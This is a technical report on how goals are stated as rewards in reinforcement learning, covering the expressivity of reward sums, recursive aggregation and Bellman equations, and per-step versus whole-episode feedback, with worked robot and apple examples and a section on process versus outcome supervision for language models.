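Suppose an owner grows apples and pears and judges a policy by the smaller of the two expected harvests. Picking only apples gives 2 apples and no pears, picking only pears gives 2 pears and no apples, and choosing between them at random gives 1 of each on average. The owner prefers the random policy, but any weighted sum of the two harvests gives that policy the mean of the other two scores, so it can't score higher than both (own working). Skalse and Abate show that weighted sums also can't represent minimum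 thresholds or strict priorities between rewards, except in trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

Their second result concerns risk aversion, which economists often describe by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to a payoff, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that if two memoryless rewards rank all traces the same way under the same discount factor γ, and γ is at least 1/2, then their returns differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Here "all traces" means every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. A memoryless reward therefore cannot reproduce the standard risk-averse functions of another reward's return, unless that return is constant.

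The matching apples show why this fails for the square root (own working). With γ = 1/2, let a robot pick one apple or none on each of the first two steps and nothing afterwards, without recording how many it carries. The four possible returns are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the utilities, which are their square roots, are about 0, 0.71, 1 and 1.22. The two traces with one apple have a combined utility of 1.71 and the other two have 1.22, but a memoryless reward must give both pairs the same total.

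The restriction can disappear in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state and the rewards stop at the ends of the branches. Any function of the return is then possible. They give little weight to this exception because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward might not work in a different environment.

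Skalse and Abate also consider *modal* tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. For example, an owner might want the robot to be able to return to the gate at all times, whether or not it ever does. In a known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But if a bridge collapses, the list changes and an ordinary reward function does not change with it. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any one environment, some ordinary reward matches the task. They also prove that no single ordinary reward matches it in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

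*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal by which rankings of stationary policies each can produce in finite environments. One of the 17 is an arbitrary function from traces to numbers, which is what this report calls a utility function. Others include the average return of memoryless rewards, *reward machines*, and *linear temporal logic*. A reward machine adds a finite state machine to a discounted reward. Linear temporal logic scores a trace 1 if a formula is true of it and 0 otherwise. A formula with the operators "always" and "eventually" can state directly that the robot must keep returning to its charging station.

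Subramani and colleagues prove that each of these three alternatives to an ordinary discounted reward can express a goal that the other two cannot. For example, a discounted reward with finite memory cannot express everything that a memoryless average can, and vice versa. Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that those below them in the comparison can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

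## Accumulation rules that can be computed one step at a time

An agent that chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps can produce more than a million different traces. If its accumulation rule works only on finished lists of rewards, the agent may have to compare every trace to find the best one. Planning takes much less computation if the agent can work out the best way to continue from each state once and reuse the answer whenever it might reach that state. The discounted return allows this, but the mean and the expected maximum allow it only if the designer changes the split. Two splits with the same return function can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to optimise.

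### A start, an update and a read-out

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* describes an accumulation rule in three parts. The *start* is the value of a statistic for an empty list of rewards. The *update*, written r ▷ x, combines one reward r with the statistic x of the rewards that come after it. The *read-out* turns the final statistic into the return. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the trace, so for the trip to the distant tree, with rewards 1, 0, 4, it uses the 4 first and the 1 last (own working).

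| Rule | Start | Update with reward r | Read-out | Statistic after 4, 0 and 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 1/2 | 0 | r plus half the old number | the number itself | 4; 2; 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | −∞ | the larger of r and the old number | the number itself | 4; 4; 4 | 4 |
| Mean | count 0, total 0 | add 1 to the count and r to the total | total/count | (1, 4); (2, 4); (3, 5) | 5/3 |
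| Variance | count 0, total 0, sum of squares 0 | add 1, r and r² | sum of squares/count − (total/count)² | (1, 4, 16); (2, 4, 16); (3, 5, 17) | 26/9 |

Updating the mean takes two numbers, because the new mean depends on how many later rewards there are as well as on their mean. The lists [3] and [3, 3, 3] both have a mean of 3, but adding a 0 to the front changes their means to 1.5 and 2.25.

The same rule can have several updates and read-outs. For example, the statistic for the mean can be the count and the running mean instead of the count and the total. The running mean stays bounded if the rewards are bounded, but the total may grow until rounding errors matter. Rounding is a bigger problem for the variance. Rewards of 1,000,000 and 1,000,002 have a variance of 1. The formula in the table subtracts 1,000,002,000,001 from 1,000,002,000,002, so a computer that keeps seven digits gets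 0 (own working). *Recursive Reward Aggregation* recommends Welford's algorithm, which updates the variance directly.

Some rules, such as the median, cannot be computed from a statistic of fixed size. Later rewards can make almost any earlier reward the median, so the calculation has to keep them all. Semivariance, which measures only deviations below the mean, has the same problem. If the statistic could be the whole list of rewards, every rule would fit the scheme, but the scheme would then save no work.

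### The Bellman equation

Suppose for now that nothing is random and that every trace ends. Fix a policy, and let τ(s) be the statistic of the rewards that the agent will receive from state s onwards. That list consists of the next reward, r(s), followed by the list from the next state, s′. The update combines exactly these two things, so

τ(s) = r(s) ▷ τ(s′),

and τ(s) equals the start if s is terminal. For the discounted sum, this becomes v(s) = r(s) + γv(s′), which is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the mean, it becomes two equations. The count from s is one more than the count from s′, and the total from s is r(s) more than the total from s′.

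These equations correctly evaluate any fixed policy. The state does not need to record past rewards, because τ describes only future rewards. A learning system has to predict two numbers per state for the mean and three for the variance, compared with one for the discounted sum.

### When the best tail makes a worse trace

To find a good policy, the usual method is to choose in each state the action whose reward, combined with the best statistic from the next state, gives the best result:

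τ*(s) = the best r(s, a) ▷ τ*(s′) over all actions a.

This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. It fails for the mean, even though the mean has a simple update.

Suppose the robot walks to a tree, for a reward of 0, and then has two options. It can pick four apples and stop, or pick three apples at each of three steps. The *tail*, or remaining part of the trace, has a mean of 4 under the first option and 3 under the second, so a robot following the equation chooses the first. But the whole trace is then 0, 4, with a mean of 2, while the second option gives 0, 3, 3, 3, with a mean of 2.25, so the option with the better tail produces the worse trace.

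*Recursive Reward Aggregation* proves the optimality equation for a policy that is best from every state. The theorem doesn't apply to this example because no such policy exists. The best policy from the tree is not the best policy from the start.

A condition on the order of tails excludes such cases. If statistic x is at least as good as y, then r ▷ x must be at least as good as r ▷ y for every reward r. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* mentions this property only as a feature of an earlier, narrower method by Cui and Yu. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) includes a version of it in its theorem on optimal policies.

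The condition is enough because, whatever the agent does now, replacing the rest of its trace with the best tail from the next state cannot make the whole trace worse. If we already know the best tail from every possible next state, the agent only has to compare the actions available now, each followed by the best tail. Repeating this argument from the end of the trace to the beginning gives the best policy (own working).

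The discounted sum meets the condition because r + γx rises with x. The maximum also meets it, but can create ties. After a reward of 5, tails with maxima of 4 and 2 both give an overall maximum of 5, so a policy that is best from the start may handle the rest of the trace badly. The mean meets the condition if all the tails from a given state have the same length, since the tail with the higher mean then has the higher total. Low variance fails the condition even when the tails have equal lengths. The tail 0, 0 has a lower variance than the tail 4, 2 (0 compared with 1), but after a reward of 4 it gives the higher variance (about 3.56 compared with 0.89; own working).

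### Loops and unique solutions

If the agent can return to a state it has already visited, the optimality equation may have more than one solution. Suppose the robot can pick one apple and stop, or wait with a reward of 0 and stay where it is. With the plain maximum, the value v of this state must equal the larger of 1 and v. The correct value is 1, but v = 7 also solves the equation. A robot that used v = 7 would wait for ever, because waiting appears to be worth 7 (own working).

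*Recursive Reward Aggregation* excludes such solutions by requiring the update to be a *contraction*, meaning that for some constant k below 1, updating any two statistics with the same reward leaves them at most k times as far apart as before. The discounted sum meets this condition with k = γ, because r cancels from the difference between r + γx and r + γy. The discounted maximum, which takes the larger of r and γx, also meets it with k = γ. With γ = 0.9, the waiting robot's equation becomes v = max(1, 0.9v), and the only solution is v = 1.

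Let D be the largest distance, in any state, between two solutions of the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Updating both solutions leaves them unchanged, but it also shrinks the distance between them to at most kD. So D is at most kD, and if D is finite it must be 0, which means the two solutions are the same. For the optimality equation, the distance must also respect the order of the statistics, meaning that if y lies between x and z, it is no further from either than they are from each other.

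If we measure distance only by the read-out, then only the read-out is unique. For example, the range of the rewards is the maximum minus the minimum, so the statistics (5, 3) and (4, 2) both have a read-out of 2 and count as the same.

A unique solution may still give the wrong policy. For example, the update r − γx, where x is the value of the tail, is a contraction, but it violates the ordering condition because it reverses the sign of x. With γ = 1/2 and a reward of 0, a tail worth 4 gives a trace worth −2, while a tail worth 3 gives a trace worth −1.5, so the better tail makes the worse trace (own working).

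For the mean, an endless loop causes a different problem, because the count in a state that leads back to itself would have to equal itself plus one. The average return of an endless trace needs another equation, g + b(s) = r(s) + b(s′), where g is the average and b is the bias. On the near loop between the gate and the row of trees, g is 1/2, and b is 1/4 at the gate and −1/4 at the end of the row. With these values, both sides of the equation equal 3/4 at the gate and 1/4 at the end of the row (own working).

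### The expected maximum

Taking the expectation before accumulating changes the result for the maximum but not for the discounted sum, as we saw with the distant tree. This matters for the Bellman equation when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1, then either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The expected maximum is 1.5, but the expected rewards are both 1, so their maximum is 1.

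A Bellman equation that stores one expected value per state gives the second answer. It stores 1 as the expected value of the tail, compares this with the first reward of 1, and returns 1.

According to *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, an early method for maximising the expected discounted maximum, published by Quah and Quek in 2006, made this mistake. One solution is to store the probability of each possible value of the statistic. If the tail's maximum is 0 or 2 with equal probability, comparing each value with 1 and keeping the larger gives 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* extends its equation for evaluating policies in this way, but leaves the question of when the equations converge to future work.

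The paper also defends the maximum of expected rewards as a valid goal in its own right, but this goal is not the expected value of any utility over traces. Suppose one policy yields the rewards 2, 0 and another yields 0, 2, so each scores 2. A policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them has expected rewards of 1 and 1, so it scores 1. If the score were the expected value of a utility over traces, it would be the mean of the other two scores, which is 2 (own working).

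An agent may know the probabilities of everything that could happen next and still not know enough to choose correctly. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the goal is to maximise the expected minimum of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between two actions, one of which is a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

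Suppose that the other action gives 0 for certain (own working). After a first reward of 1, the gamble is better, because the expected minimum is 0.7 with it and 0 without it. After a first reward of −1, the certain 0 is better, because the expected minimum is −1.1 with the gamble and −1 without it. An agent that remembers the first reward can get −0.15 on average, compared with −0.2 for always gambling and −0.5 for always taking the certain 0. The best action therefore depends on a past reward, even though neither the rewards nor the transitions depend on the past.

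### Conditions on dynamics, return and uncertainty

Rosas and colleagues ask more generally when a Bellman equation exists. They split a decision problem into the process that produces traces, the return of each trace, and the treatment of uncertainty, which turns the possible returns into one number. This number is usually the expected value, but a cautious owner might use the worst case.

- *Dynamics.* The probabilities of the next state depend only on the action and on a summary of the history that the agent can update at each step. In the simplest case, the summary is the current state.
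- *Return.* The return has the form ℓ_0 ⊕ ℓ_1 ⊕ ℓ_2 ⊕ …, where ⊕ is an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, for which the grouping of the terms makes no difference. Each term ℓ depends on the action, the next state and a summary of the history, which may differ from the one for the dynamics.
- *Uncertainty.* Evaluating uncertain events in stages must give the same result as evaluating them all at once. Also, if u is already known and Y is still uncertain, the value of u ⊕ Y must depend only on u and the value of Y.

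If all three hold, the value of a policy that uses only the two summaries satisfies a Bellman equation on those summaries. The second theorem extends this to the best policy, assuming one exists. It also requires that neither the treatment of uncertainty nor the combination of u with a value reverses an order.

The expected sum meets the condition on uncertainty, because the expected value of u + Y is u plus the expected value of Y. The expected maximum doesn't meet it, because an even chance of 0 or 2 has the same expected value as a guaranteed 1, but after a reward of 1 the expected maxima are 1.5 and 1. The mean fails even without chance, because the tails 3 and 3, 3, 3 have the same mean, but after a 0 the means are 1.5 and 2.25 (own working).

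Some cautious treatments of uncertainty also cannot be computed one step at a time. *Conditional value at risk* is the mean of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst half. If four equally likely returns are 1, 3, 5 and 7, it is 2. Suppose one coin toss chooses between the pairs (1, 7) and (3, 5), and a second toss picks a number from the chosen pair. Taking the worst half at each stage gives 1 and 3 for the two pairs, and then 1 overall instead of 2 (own working).

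The geometric mean fails the other part of the condition when rewards add up. It gives an even chance of 1 or 4 the same value as a certain 2, since √(1 × 4) = 2. If the robot already has 5, the totals are 6 or 9 against a certain 7, and the gamble is worth √54, or about 7.35 (own working). The geometric mean is one of a class of averages that transform the outcomes, take the mean and then reverse the transformation. Rosas and colleagues note that within this class only the exponential family, (1/β) log E[exp(βY)], meets the condition. Adding u to Y multiplies the exponential by exp(βu), so taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives a result that is u higher.

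### Restoring a failed condition

When a condition fails, the designer can often restore it by enlarging the state. If the transition probabilities change with time, adding a clock restores the condition on dynamics. If the agent cannot see the true state, it can use its probabilities for the possible states as the summary. Reward machines restore the condition on the return by tracking progress through a task. Using the whole history as the summary always satisfies the condition on dynamics, but Rosas and colleagues point out that it compresses nothing, so the resulting equation is generally intractable.

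The expected maximum requires changing both the state and the return. The designer can again reward the robot for each improvement on its best haul so far, starting from 0, and record that haul in the state. The operation ⊕ is now addition, so the condition on uncertainty holds. In the earlier example, the first improvement is 1 and the second is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected sum is 1.5, which equals the expected maximum (own working).

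Changing the return can also make the geometric mean computable one step at a time. An owner can replace the return with its logarithm and take the ordinary expected value, which ranks policies in the same order as the geometric mean. If the rewards multiply, as an investment's growth factors do, the logarithm turns their product into a sum, and the usual Bellman equation applies. If the rewards add up, the logarithm of their total does not split into one term per step, so the state must also include the running total (own working).

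For conditional value at risk, Rosas and colleagues change the probabilities instead. In the example with four returns, the ordinary expected value becomes 2 if 1 and 3 each get a probability of one half and the others get zero. But the new probabilities depend on which traces have the worst returns, so the designer has to know the returns first. They also change from one policy to another, which makes this fix harder to use for finding a policy than for evaluating one (own working).

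### Changing the reward and keeping the algorithm

Nägele and colleagues turn the first kind of repair into a general method for traces that end. The new reward at each step is the amount by which that step changes the return so far, so the new rewards add up to the final return. They add to the state whatever numbers are needed to calculate this change. The maximum requires the best reward so far, the mean requires the count and the total, and the Sharpe ratio requires the count, the mean and the mean of the squared rewards.

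They prove that, for every policy on the enlarged state, the expected sum of new rewards equals the expected return under the original rule. Finding the best policy is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and existing guarantees, such as the convergence of Q-learning, apply unchanged.

The method makes the right choice in the example where the best tail failed (own working). At the tree, the enlarged state records one step and a total of 0. Picking four apples raises the running mean from 0 to 2, for a reward of 2. Picking three apples three times raises it to 1.5, 2 and 2.25, for rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 2.25, so the longer option is better. If the robot had picked ten apples on its way, picking four would give a mean of 7 and the longer option a mean of 4.75, so picking four would be better. A robot that does not remember its earlier rewards cannot make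 the right choice in both cases.

For an arbitrary rule, the memory added to the state may be the full list of past rewards, which grows with the trace. Nägele and colleagues give conditions under which a memory of fixed size is enough, and they found small statistics for every rule they studied. Even a small statistic can multiply the number of states. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) points out that what an agent learns about transitions from a state s with memory q does not help it with the same s and a different memory q′, although the environment behaves identically in both. This applies to methods that treat every combination of state and memory as a separate state. A method could avoid the repetition by learning the transitions of s once and calculating the memory from its known rule.

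*Recursive Reward Aggregation* leaves the state and the rewards unchanged and modifies the learning algorithm to predict the statistic of the future. This saves memory, but the algorithm still chooses actions by comparing tails. Many modern algorithms make this comparison using an action's *advantage*, which is its value minus the average value of what the policy does in that state. At the tree, picking four apples has the higher advantage, so these algorithms tend to make the same wrong choice as the optimality equation (own working). Comparing tails makes no difference for rules such as the discounted sum, but for the mean, the variance and the Sharpe ratio, only the enlarged state guarantees that the best policy for the new problem is also best for the original goal.

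### Experiments with different rules

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* tests its method on four kinds of task. In a three-by-four grid, the agent receives a small penalty at each step, which varies between cells, and a positive reward at the goal. With the discounted maximum, a modified version of Q-learning ignored the penalties and preferred short paths. With the minimum, it avoided the steps with the largest penalties, and with the mean, it sought a high reward per step. Since the mean violates the ordering condition, the policy learned with it is not guaranteed to have the highest mean reward.

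In the second task, an agent crossed a windy plane where rewards were higher near the centre. The agent followed paths with high rewards when the accumulation rule was the maximum, and was more conservative when it was the minimum. A mean with a penalty for variance gave a path between these extremes.

The third group consists of simulated physics tasks, including Lunar Lander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft. Results for five rules were averaged over four random seeds. With the discounted sum, the spacecraft descended smoothly and used little fuel. The discounted maximum led to aggressive thrust and a higher risk of crashing, while the minimum led to a cautious descent. Adding the discounted maximum to the sum changed little. Subtracting the variance from the sum kept the spacecraft in the air until the mission ended. Landing brings one very large reward and crashing brings one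 very large penalty, so either would increase the variance.

These results show that changing only the accumulation rule can change behaviour completely. They don't show that one rule is better than another, because each agent pursued a different goal. The designers of Lunar Lander presumably chose its rewards with a sum in mind, so it is not surprising that the sum produced the most sensible landings.

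The fourth task does have a common measure of success, the Sharpe ratio in a test period. Agents divided their money among 11 sector indices of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. Over five random seeds, the mean Sharpe ratio (± standard deviation) was 1.12 ± 0.92 for the new method, 0.48 ± 0.79 for the method of Nägele and colleagues, and 0.29 ± 1.22 for an older method that rewards an approximation of the Sharpe ratio at each step.

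This is weak evidence for the new method. If we treat the runs as independent and roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for its advantage is about −0.6 to 1.9 over the method of Nägele and colleagues, and about −0.8 to 2.4 over the approximation (own working). Both intervals include zero. The theory also gives little support, because markets are uncertain and the theorems on unique and optimal solutions cover only deterministic environments.

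Nägele and colleagues had run a similar experiment on the same market data. In the training years, optimising the exact Sharpe ratio gave 13.33 ± 1.14, against 10.51 ± 1.65 for the approximation. In the test years the results were 0.51 ± 0.09 and 0.53 ± 0.26, not a significant difference. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning the agents had learned features of the training years that did not recur. On this evidence, a more exact accumulation rule improves an agent's performance on its training task, but in these markets the change from training years to test years affects performance far more than the choice of rule.

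Their own Lunar Lander experiment avoids this problem, because training and testing use the same simulator. They subtracted a multiple of the spacecraft's highest speed from the usual sum of rewards, and compared this with subtracting a multiple of the squared speed at every step. They trained five agents for each setting, and penalising the highest speed consistently gave a better trade-off between the original reward and the highest speed. The agents penalised for squared speed were not trained to minimise the highest speed, so the result mainly shows how much is lost by replacing the intended goal with one that is a sum.

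## What per-step feedback gives a learner

The method of Nägele and colleagues rewards an agent at each step with the change in its return so far. A designer could instead give the whole return as one reward at the end, and the total would be the same on every trace. But this *end-of-trace feedback* comes late, or never in a task without an end, such as routing packets, and it does not show which steps produced the return. *Incremental feedback* arrives during the trace, which is the main reason learning systems keep a split that the goal itself does not require. In the examples below, the benefit ranges from nothing to needing 11 traces instead of half a million.

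### One update of each kind

Suppose the robot picks one apple at the first tree and then either stops or walks to the distant tree, which has four apples half the time and none otherwise. With a plain sum, stopping gives a return of 1, and walking gives 5 or 1. The robot currently walks half the time, so its average return is 2. The calculations throughout this example are my own.

A simple way to learn from whole-trace scores is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, mention as a natural approach. It makes every action in a trace more likely if the return was above average, and less likely if the return was below average. Let θ be the robot's preference for walking, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be its probability of walking, so that θ starts at 0. After a trace in which the robot walked, the update is

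θ ← θ + α·(G − b)·(1 − p),

where α is the learning rate, G the return and b the average return. With α = 0.1, a full tree changes θ by 0.1 × (5 − 2) × 0.5 = 0.15, and an empty tree changes it by 0.1 × (1 − 2) × 0.5 = −0.05. Walking is the better choice, but half of the updates that follow it point the wrong way. They average +0.05, so the robot does learn to walk in the end. Any earlier choice on the same trace, such as which branch to pick from at the first tree, gets the same factor G − b, although it had no influence on the distant tree.

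A *temporal-difference* update needs only the reward of one step and the estimated value of the next state. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the rewards still to come from each state s. After each step it makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α·(r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

The expression r + γV(s′) comes from the Bellman equation, with an estimate in place of the true value. We can set γ to 1 because every trace ends. Suppose the estimates are already correct. The distant tree has a value of 2, and the moment after the first pick has a value of 1, the mean of 0 for stopping and 2 for walking. When the robot reaches the distant tree, the quantity in brackets, called the *temporal-difference error*, is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1.

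Many algorithms use this error instead of G − b to train the policy. The preference θ then rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is the average of the two end-of-trace updates. The robot makes this update on arrival, before it finds out whether the tree is full, so the update does not depend on luck.

However, errors in V lead to errors in the policy. If the learner overrates the distant tree, every update on arrival is too large, and this error does not average out over traces as luck does. Information about rewards also reaches earlier states slowly. If every trace has 100 steps with a single reward at the end, and all estimates start at 0, the first trace changes only the value of the last state. The second also changes the value of the state before it, and the first state's value does not change until the hundredth trace. REINFORCE changes the probabilities of all 100 actions after the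 first trace. TD(λ) methods lie between the two, and λ sets how much weight they give to rewards several steps ahead.

### A hundred coin tosses

Per-step rewards can remove noise from a learner's feedback. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. A single reward has a variance of 0.25, and since the variances of independent rewards add up, the total has a variance of 25.

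Suppose that a different action at one step raises the chance of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 and affects nothing else. To measure this difference with a standard error of 0.05, a learner that sees the reward for that step needs about 200 traces with each action, while a learner that sees only the total needs about 20,000 (own working). The required number of traces is proportional to the variance, so the ratio is 100. The learner could vary its actions at all 100 steps in the same traces and separate their effects by regression, but the ratio would stay the same because the total still includes the noise of the other 99 rewards.

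The hundredfold advantage holds only if an action affects just the reward at its own step. If it may affect everything that follows, the learner also has to count the later rewards. For an action halfway through the trace, the variance of their sum is about 12.5, so per-step feedback halves the number of traces needed instead of dividing it by 100. For an action at the first step, it doesn't reduce the number at all. Temporal-difference learning can recover much of the advantage, but only if V is accurate, because it uses V(s′) in place of all the later rewards.

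The advantage also disappears if all the steps have the same unknown mean reward. If the robot is in the same state and takes the same action at all 100 steps, averaging the 100 separate rewards gives the same estimate of the action's mean reward as dividing the total by 100. Separate rewards also don't help a designer who only wants to compare the average totals of two complete policies.

### Learning from one score per episode

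Efroni and colleagues studied an agent that sees the states and actions of a finite trace, called an *episode*, but receives only the sum of its rewards. They assumed that the rewards lie between 0 and 1, are memoryless and do not depend on the time. The agent can then infer the rewards from the sums. For example, if two picks from the left branch and one from the right score 5, and one from the left and two from the right score 4, then a left pick is worth 2 and a right pick 1 (own working). Because real scores are noisy, the agent uses least squares, which finds the rewards that best fit all the sums.

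For the owner who can sell only a matching pair of apples, an agent trained on memoryless rewards fitted by least squares learns nothing about which pairs to pick. The fit gives each colour a reward of 0.25 and therefore predicts 0.5 for every trace (own working).

Theorists measure a learner's performance by its *regret*, the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. The bounds below are for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

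| Feedback | What the agent knows | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, optimistic algorithm | the transition probabilities | SA·H·√K |
| Sum, randomised algorithm | the transition probabilities | (SA)^(3/2)·H·√K |
| Sum, randomised algorithm | neither rewards nor transitions | S²·A^(3/2)·H^(3/2)·√K, if SA ≥ H |
| Every reward | neither rewards nor transitions | H·√(SAK) |

All four bounds grow with √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The optimistic algorithm has the best bound for summed feedback, but each decision requires solving a problem that is computationally hard in general. The randomised algorithms add noise to the estimated rewards and then plan as usual. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the third bound is about 570 times the fourth (own working). This gap may be due to the proof method as much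 as to the feedback. Efroni and colleagues left open whether better bounds were possible, and in 2025 Zhang and colleagues proved a nearly optimal one for this setting.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduced the feedback to one success-or-failure label per episode. They assume that the chance of success is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of a score z, which is a weighted sum of known features of the trace with unknown weights. The features can describe the trace as a whole, so a memoryless reward doesn't have to exist. Their first algorithm has regret that grows with √N over N episodes, but finding its policy may take too much computation. An efficient version works when the features add up over the steps and the agent can explore the environment thoroughly. Its regret grows with N^(2/3), which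 for a million episodes is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Even when the features add up over the steps, the best policy may depend on the past. Suppose an agent can gamble at the last step, gaining or losing 2 points with equal probability. Gambling raises its chance of success from 4.7% to 13.8% if its score is −3, but lowers it from 95.3% to 86.2% if its score is 3 (own working). The bounds also contain a factor that can grow exponentially with the maximum size of the weights, because a label carries little information when success or failure is almost certain.

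### Feedback on parts of a trace

If one score per episode gives too little feedback and scoring every step is too much work, a person could rate a drive in sections, such as each junction or parking manoeuvre. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and show that the effect of m on regret depends on what the rater reports.

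If the feedback is a thumbs up or down, with logistic probability, shorter segments help a learner a great deal. With H steps per episode and m segments, the regret contains the factor exp(H·r/(2m)), where r is the largest possible size of a reward. Du and colleagues prove that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. A learner can soon tell apart segments with total rewards of 0 and 1, because they get a thumbs up 50% and 73% of the time. Totals of 9 and 10 take much longer to tell apart, because they get a thumbs down only about 12 and 5 times in 100,000 (own working). In their experiment, with 100 steps per episode and r = 0.5, the factor is about 70 billion for one segment and 3.5 for 20, and the measured regret fell steeply as the number of segments grew.

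Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend this result to very large environments, where rewards are weighted sums of d known features. Their lower bound also contains a factor of √m. With the settings of the experiment by Du and colleagues, the combined factor is smallest at 50 segments and slightly larger at 100, because very short segments have rewards close to 0 and their labels are close to 50/50 (own working). Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trace, but equal segments still had the best guarantee in their analysis.

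These results are for the worst case, where totals are far from 0. A rater who compares each drive with a typical one, instead of applying a fixed standard, would keep the labels in the informative range (own working).

If the report is the sum of the rewards in each segment, the number of segments, m, hardly matters. More segments provide more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps. Du and colleagues explain that these two effects cancel for the expected total of an episode, which is all that a policy's performance depends on. In their experiment, on a smaller problem with 3 states and 5 actions, regret fell only slightly at large m.

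This need not contradict the hundredfold advantage in the coin-toss example. The upper and lower bounds of Du and colleagues depend on H and m in the same way but differ by a factor of √(SA). If each of the 100 steps is a separate state with two actions, this factor is about 14 (own working), which leaves room for separate rewards to help. Liu and colleagues do have matching bounds, both proportional to d√(HK). But in the environment they use for the lower bound, each reward already mixes the effects of all the unknown weights, so splitting the total into steps does not separate those effects. Separate rewards are most useful when different steps depend on different unknowns.

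In all these results, the agent sees its own states and actions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhuo and colleagues in which the agent sees only the total. Worst-case regret then grows exponentially with episode length.

### Step rewards that contain extra information

Suppose a robot has to open a gate by making 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence works. The utility is 1 for the correct sequence and 0 for all others. With end-of-trace feedback, the robot can only try one sequence after another, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average. Suppose instead that the reward is −1 at the first wrong choice and 0 at every other step. The rewards sum to the utility minus 1, so the goal is the same. From each failed attempt, the robot learns which choice to reverse and that all the earlier ones were correct. It makes 10 wrong guesses on average, so it opens the gate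 on about the eleventh attempt (own working).

The rewards help so much because whoever designed them knew the sequence. The robot could not have worked out the rewards from its failures, since every failure has a utility of 0. The robot at the first tree, by contrast, gained its advantage from its own value estimates. These two kinds of benefit are easy to confuse because the learner receives a number at each step in both cases.

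Two theoretical results from 2025 appear to disagree about how large the benefit can be. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) establishes an exponential gap between feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from steps, except for factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their theorem assumes that the data cover the relevant behaviour well. In the locked-gate example, this means the right sequence cannot be vanishingly rare in the data, but finding that sequence is the whole difficulty. A polynomial factor can also be large. The factor of 100 in the coin-toss example is consistent with the theorem because it equals the number of steps.

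### Redistributing a delayed return

A learner that receives only a final score can still produce its own rewards for individual steps. The best-known early method is RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019). As *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum* (Wang, Ye and Liu, 2019) describes it, RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network to predict the delayed reward at each step of the trace, then redistributes that reward to earlier steps according to the prediction error or an analysis of the network's internal state.

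If the predictions are exact, the robot at the first tree has an expected return of 2 before its decision and 3 once it sets off, and then a return of 5 or 1. Rewarding each change in expected return gives +1 for setting off and then +2 or −2 for the state of the tree (own working). These rewards equal the temporal-difference errors, but the network learns to predict the final return directly from each part of the trace, so information about the return does not have to pass back one state per trace. Wang and colleagues object that a heuristic redistribution is not guaranteed to speed up learning or improve performance. An inaccurate prediction can assign reward to the wrong step, even though the total remains correct.

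*AutoPSV* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models that solve problems in several steps. It trains a model only on whether final answers are correct, and the model learns to score an unfinished solution by estimating its chance of reaching a correct answer. The method places the first error where the score first drops by more than a set threshold from one step to the next. A second round of training uses the resulting step labels, so no human has to judge individual steps.

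### Step rewards and outcome rewards in language models

Researchers who train language models call feedback on final answers *outcome supervision* and feedback on intermediate steps *process supervision*. Lightman and colleagues made an influential early comparison of the two in 2023, using *verifiers*, which are models that judge candidate solutions to mathematical problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), verifiers trained on human judgements of every step improved performance by about 8% compared with those trained on final answers. Like the designer of the gate's rewards, the people who labelled the steps knew things that the final answers did not show. The experiment also did not use the step judgements as rewards for training the model that wrote the solutions.

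Jia and colleagues suspect that any practical benefit of process supervision comes from weaknesses in the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. They also prove that if a system can check answers or continue a solution from any point, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal reward for the steps. A system could estimate these advantages by finishing each partial solution several times and counting the correct answers.

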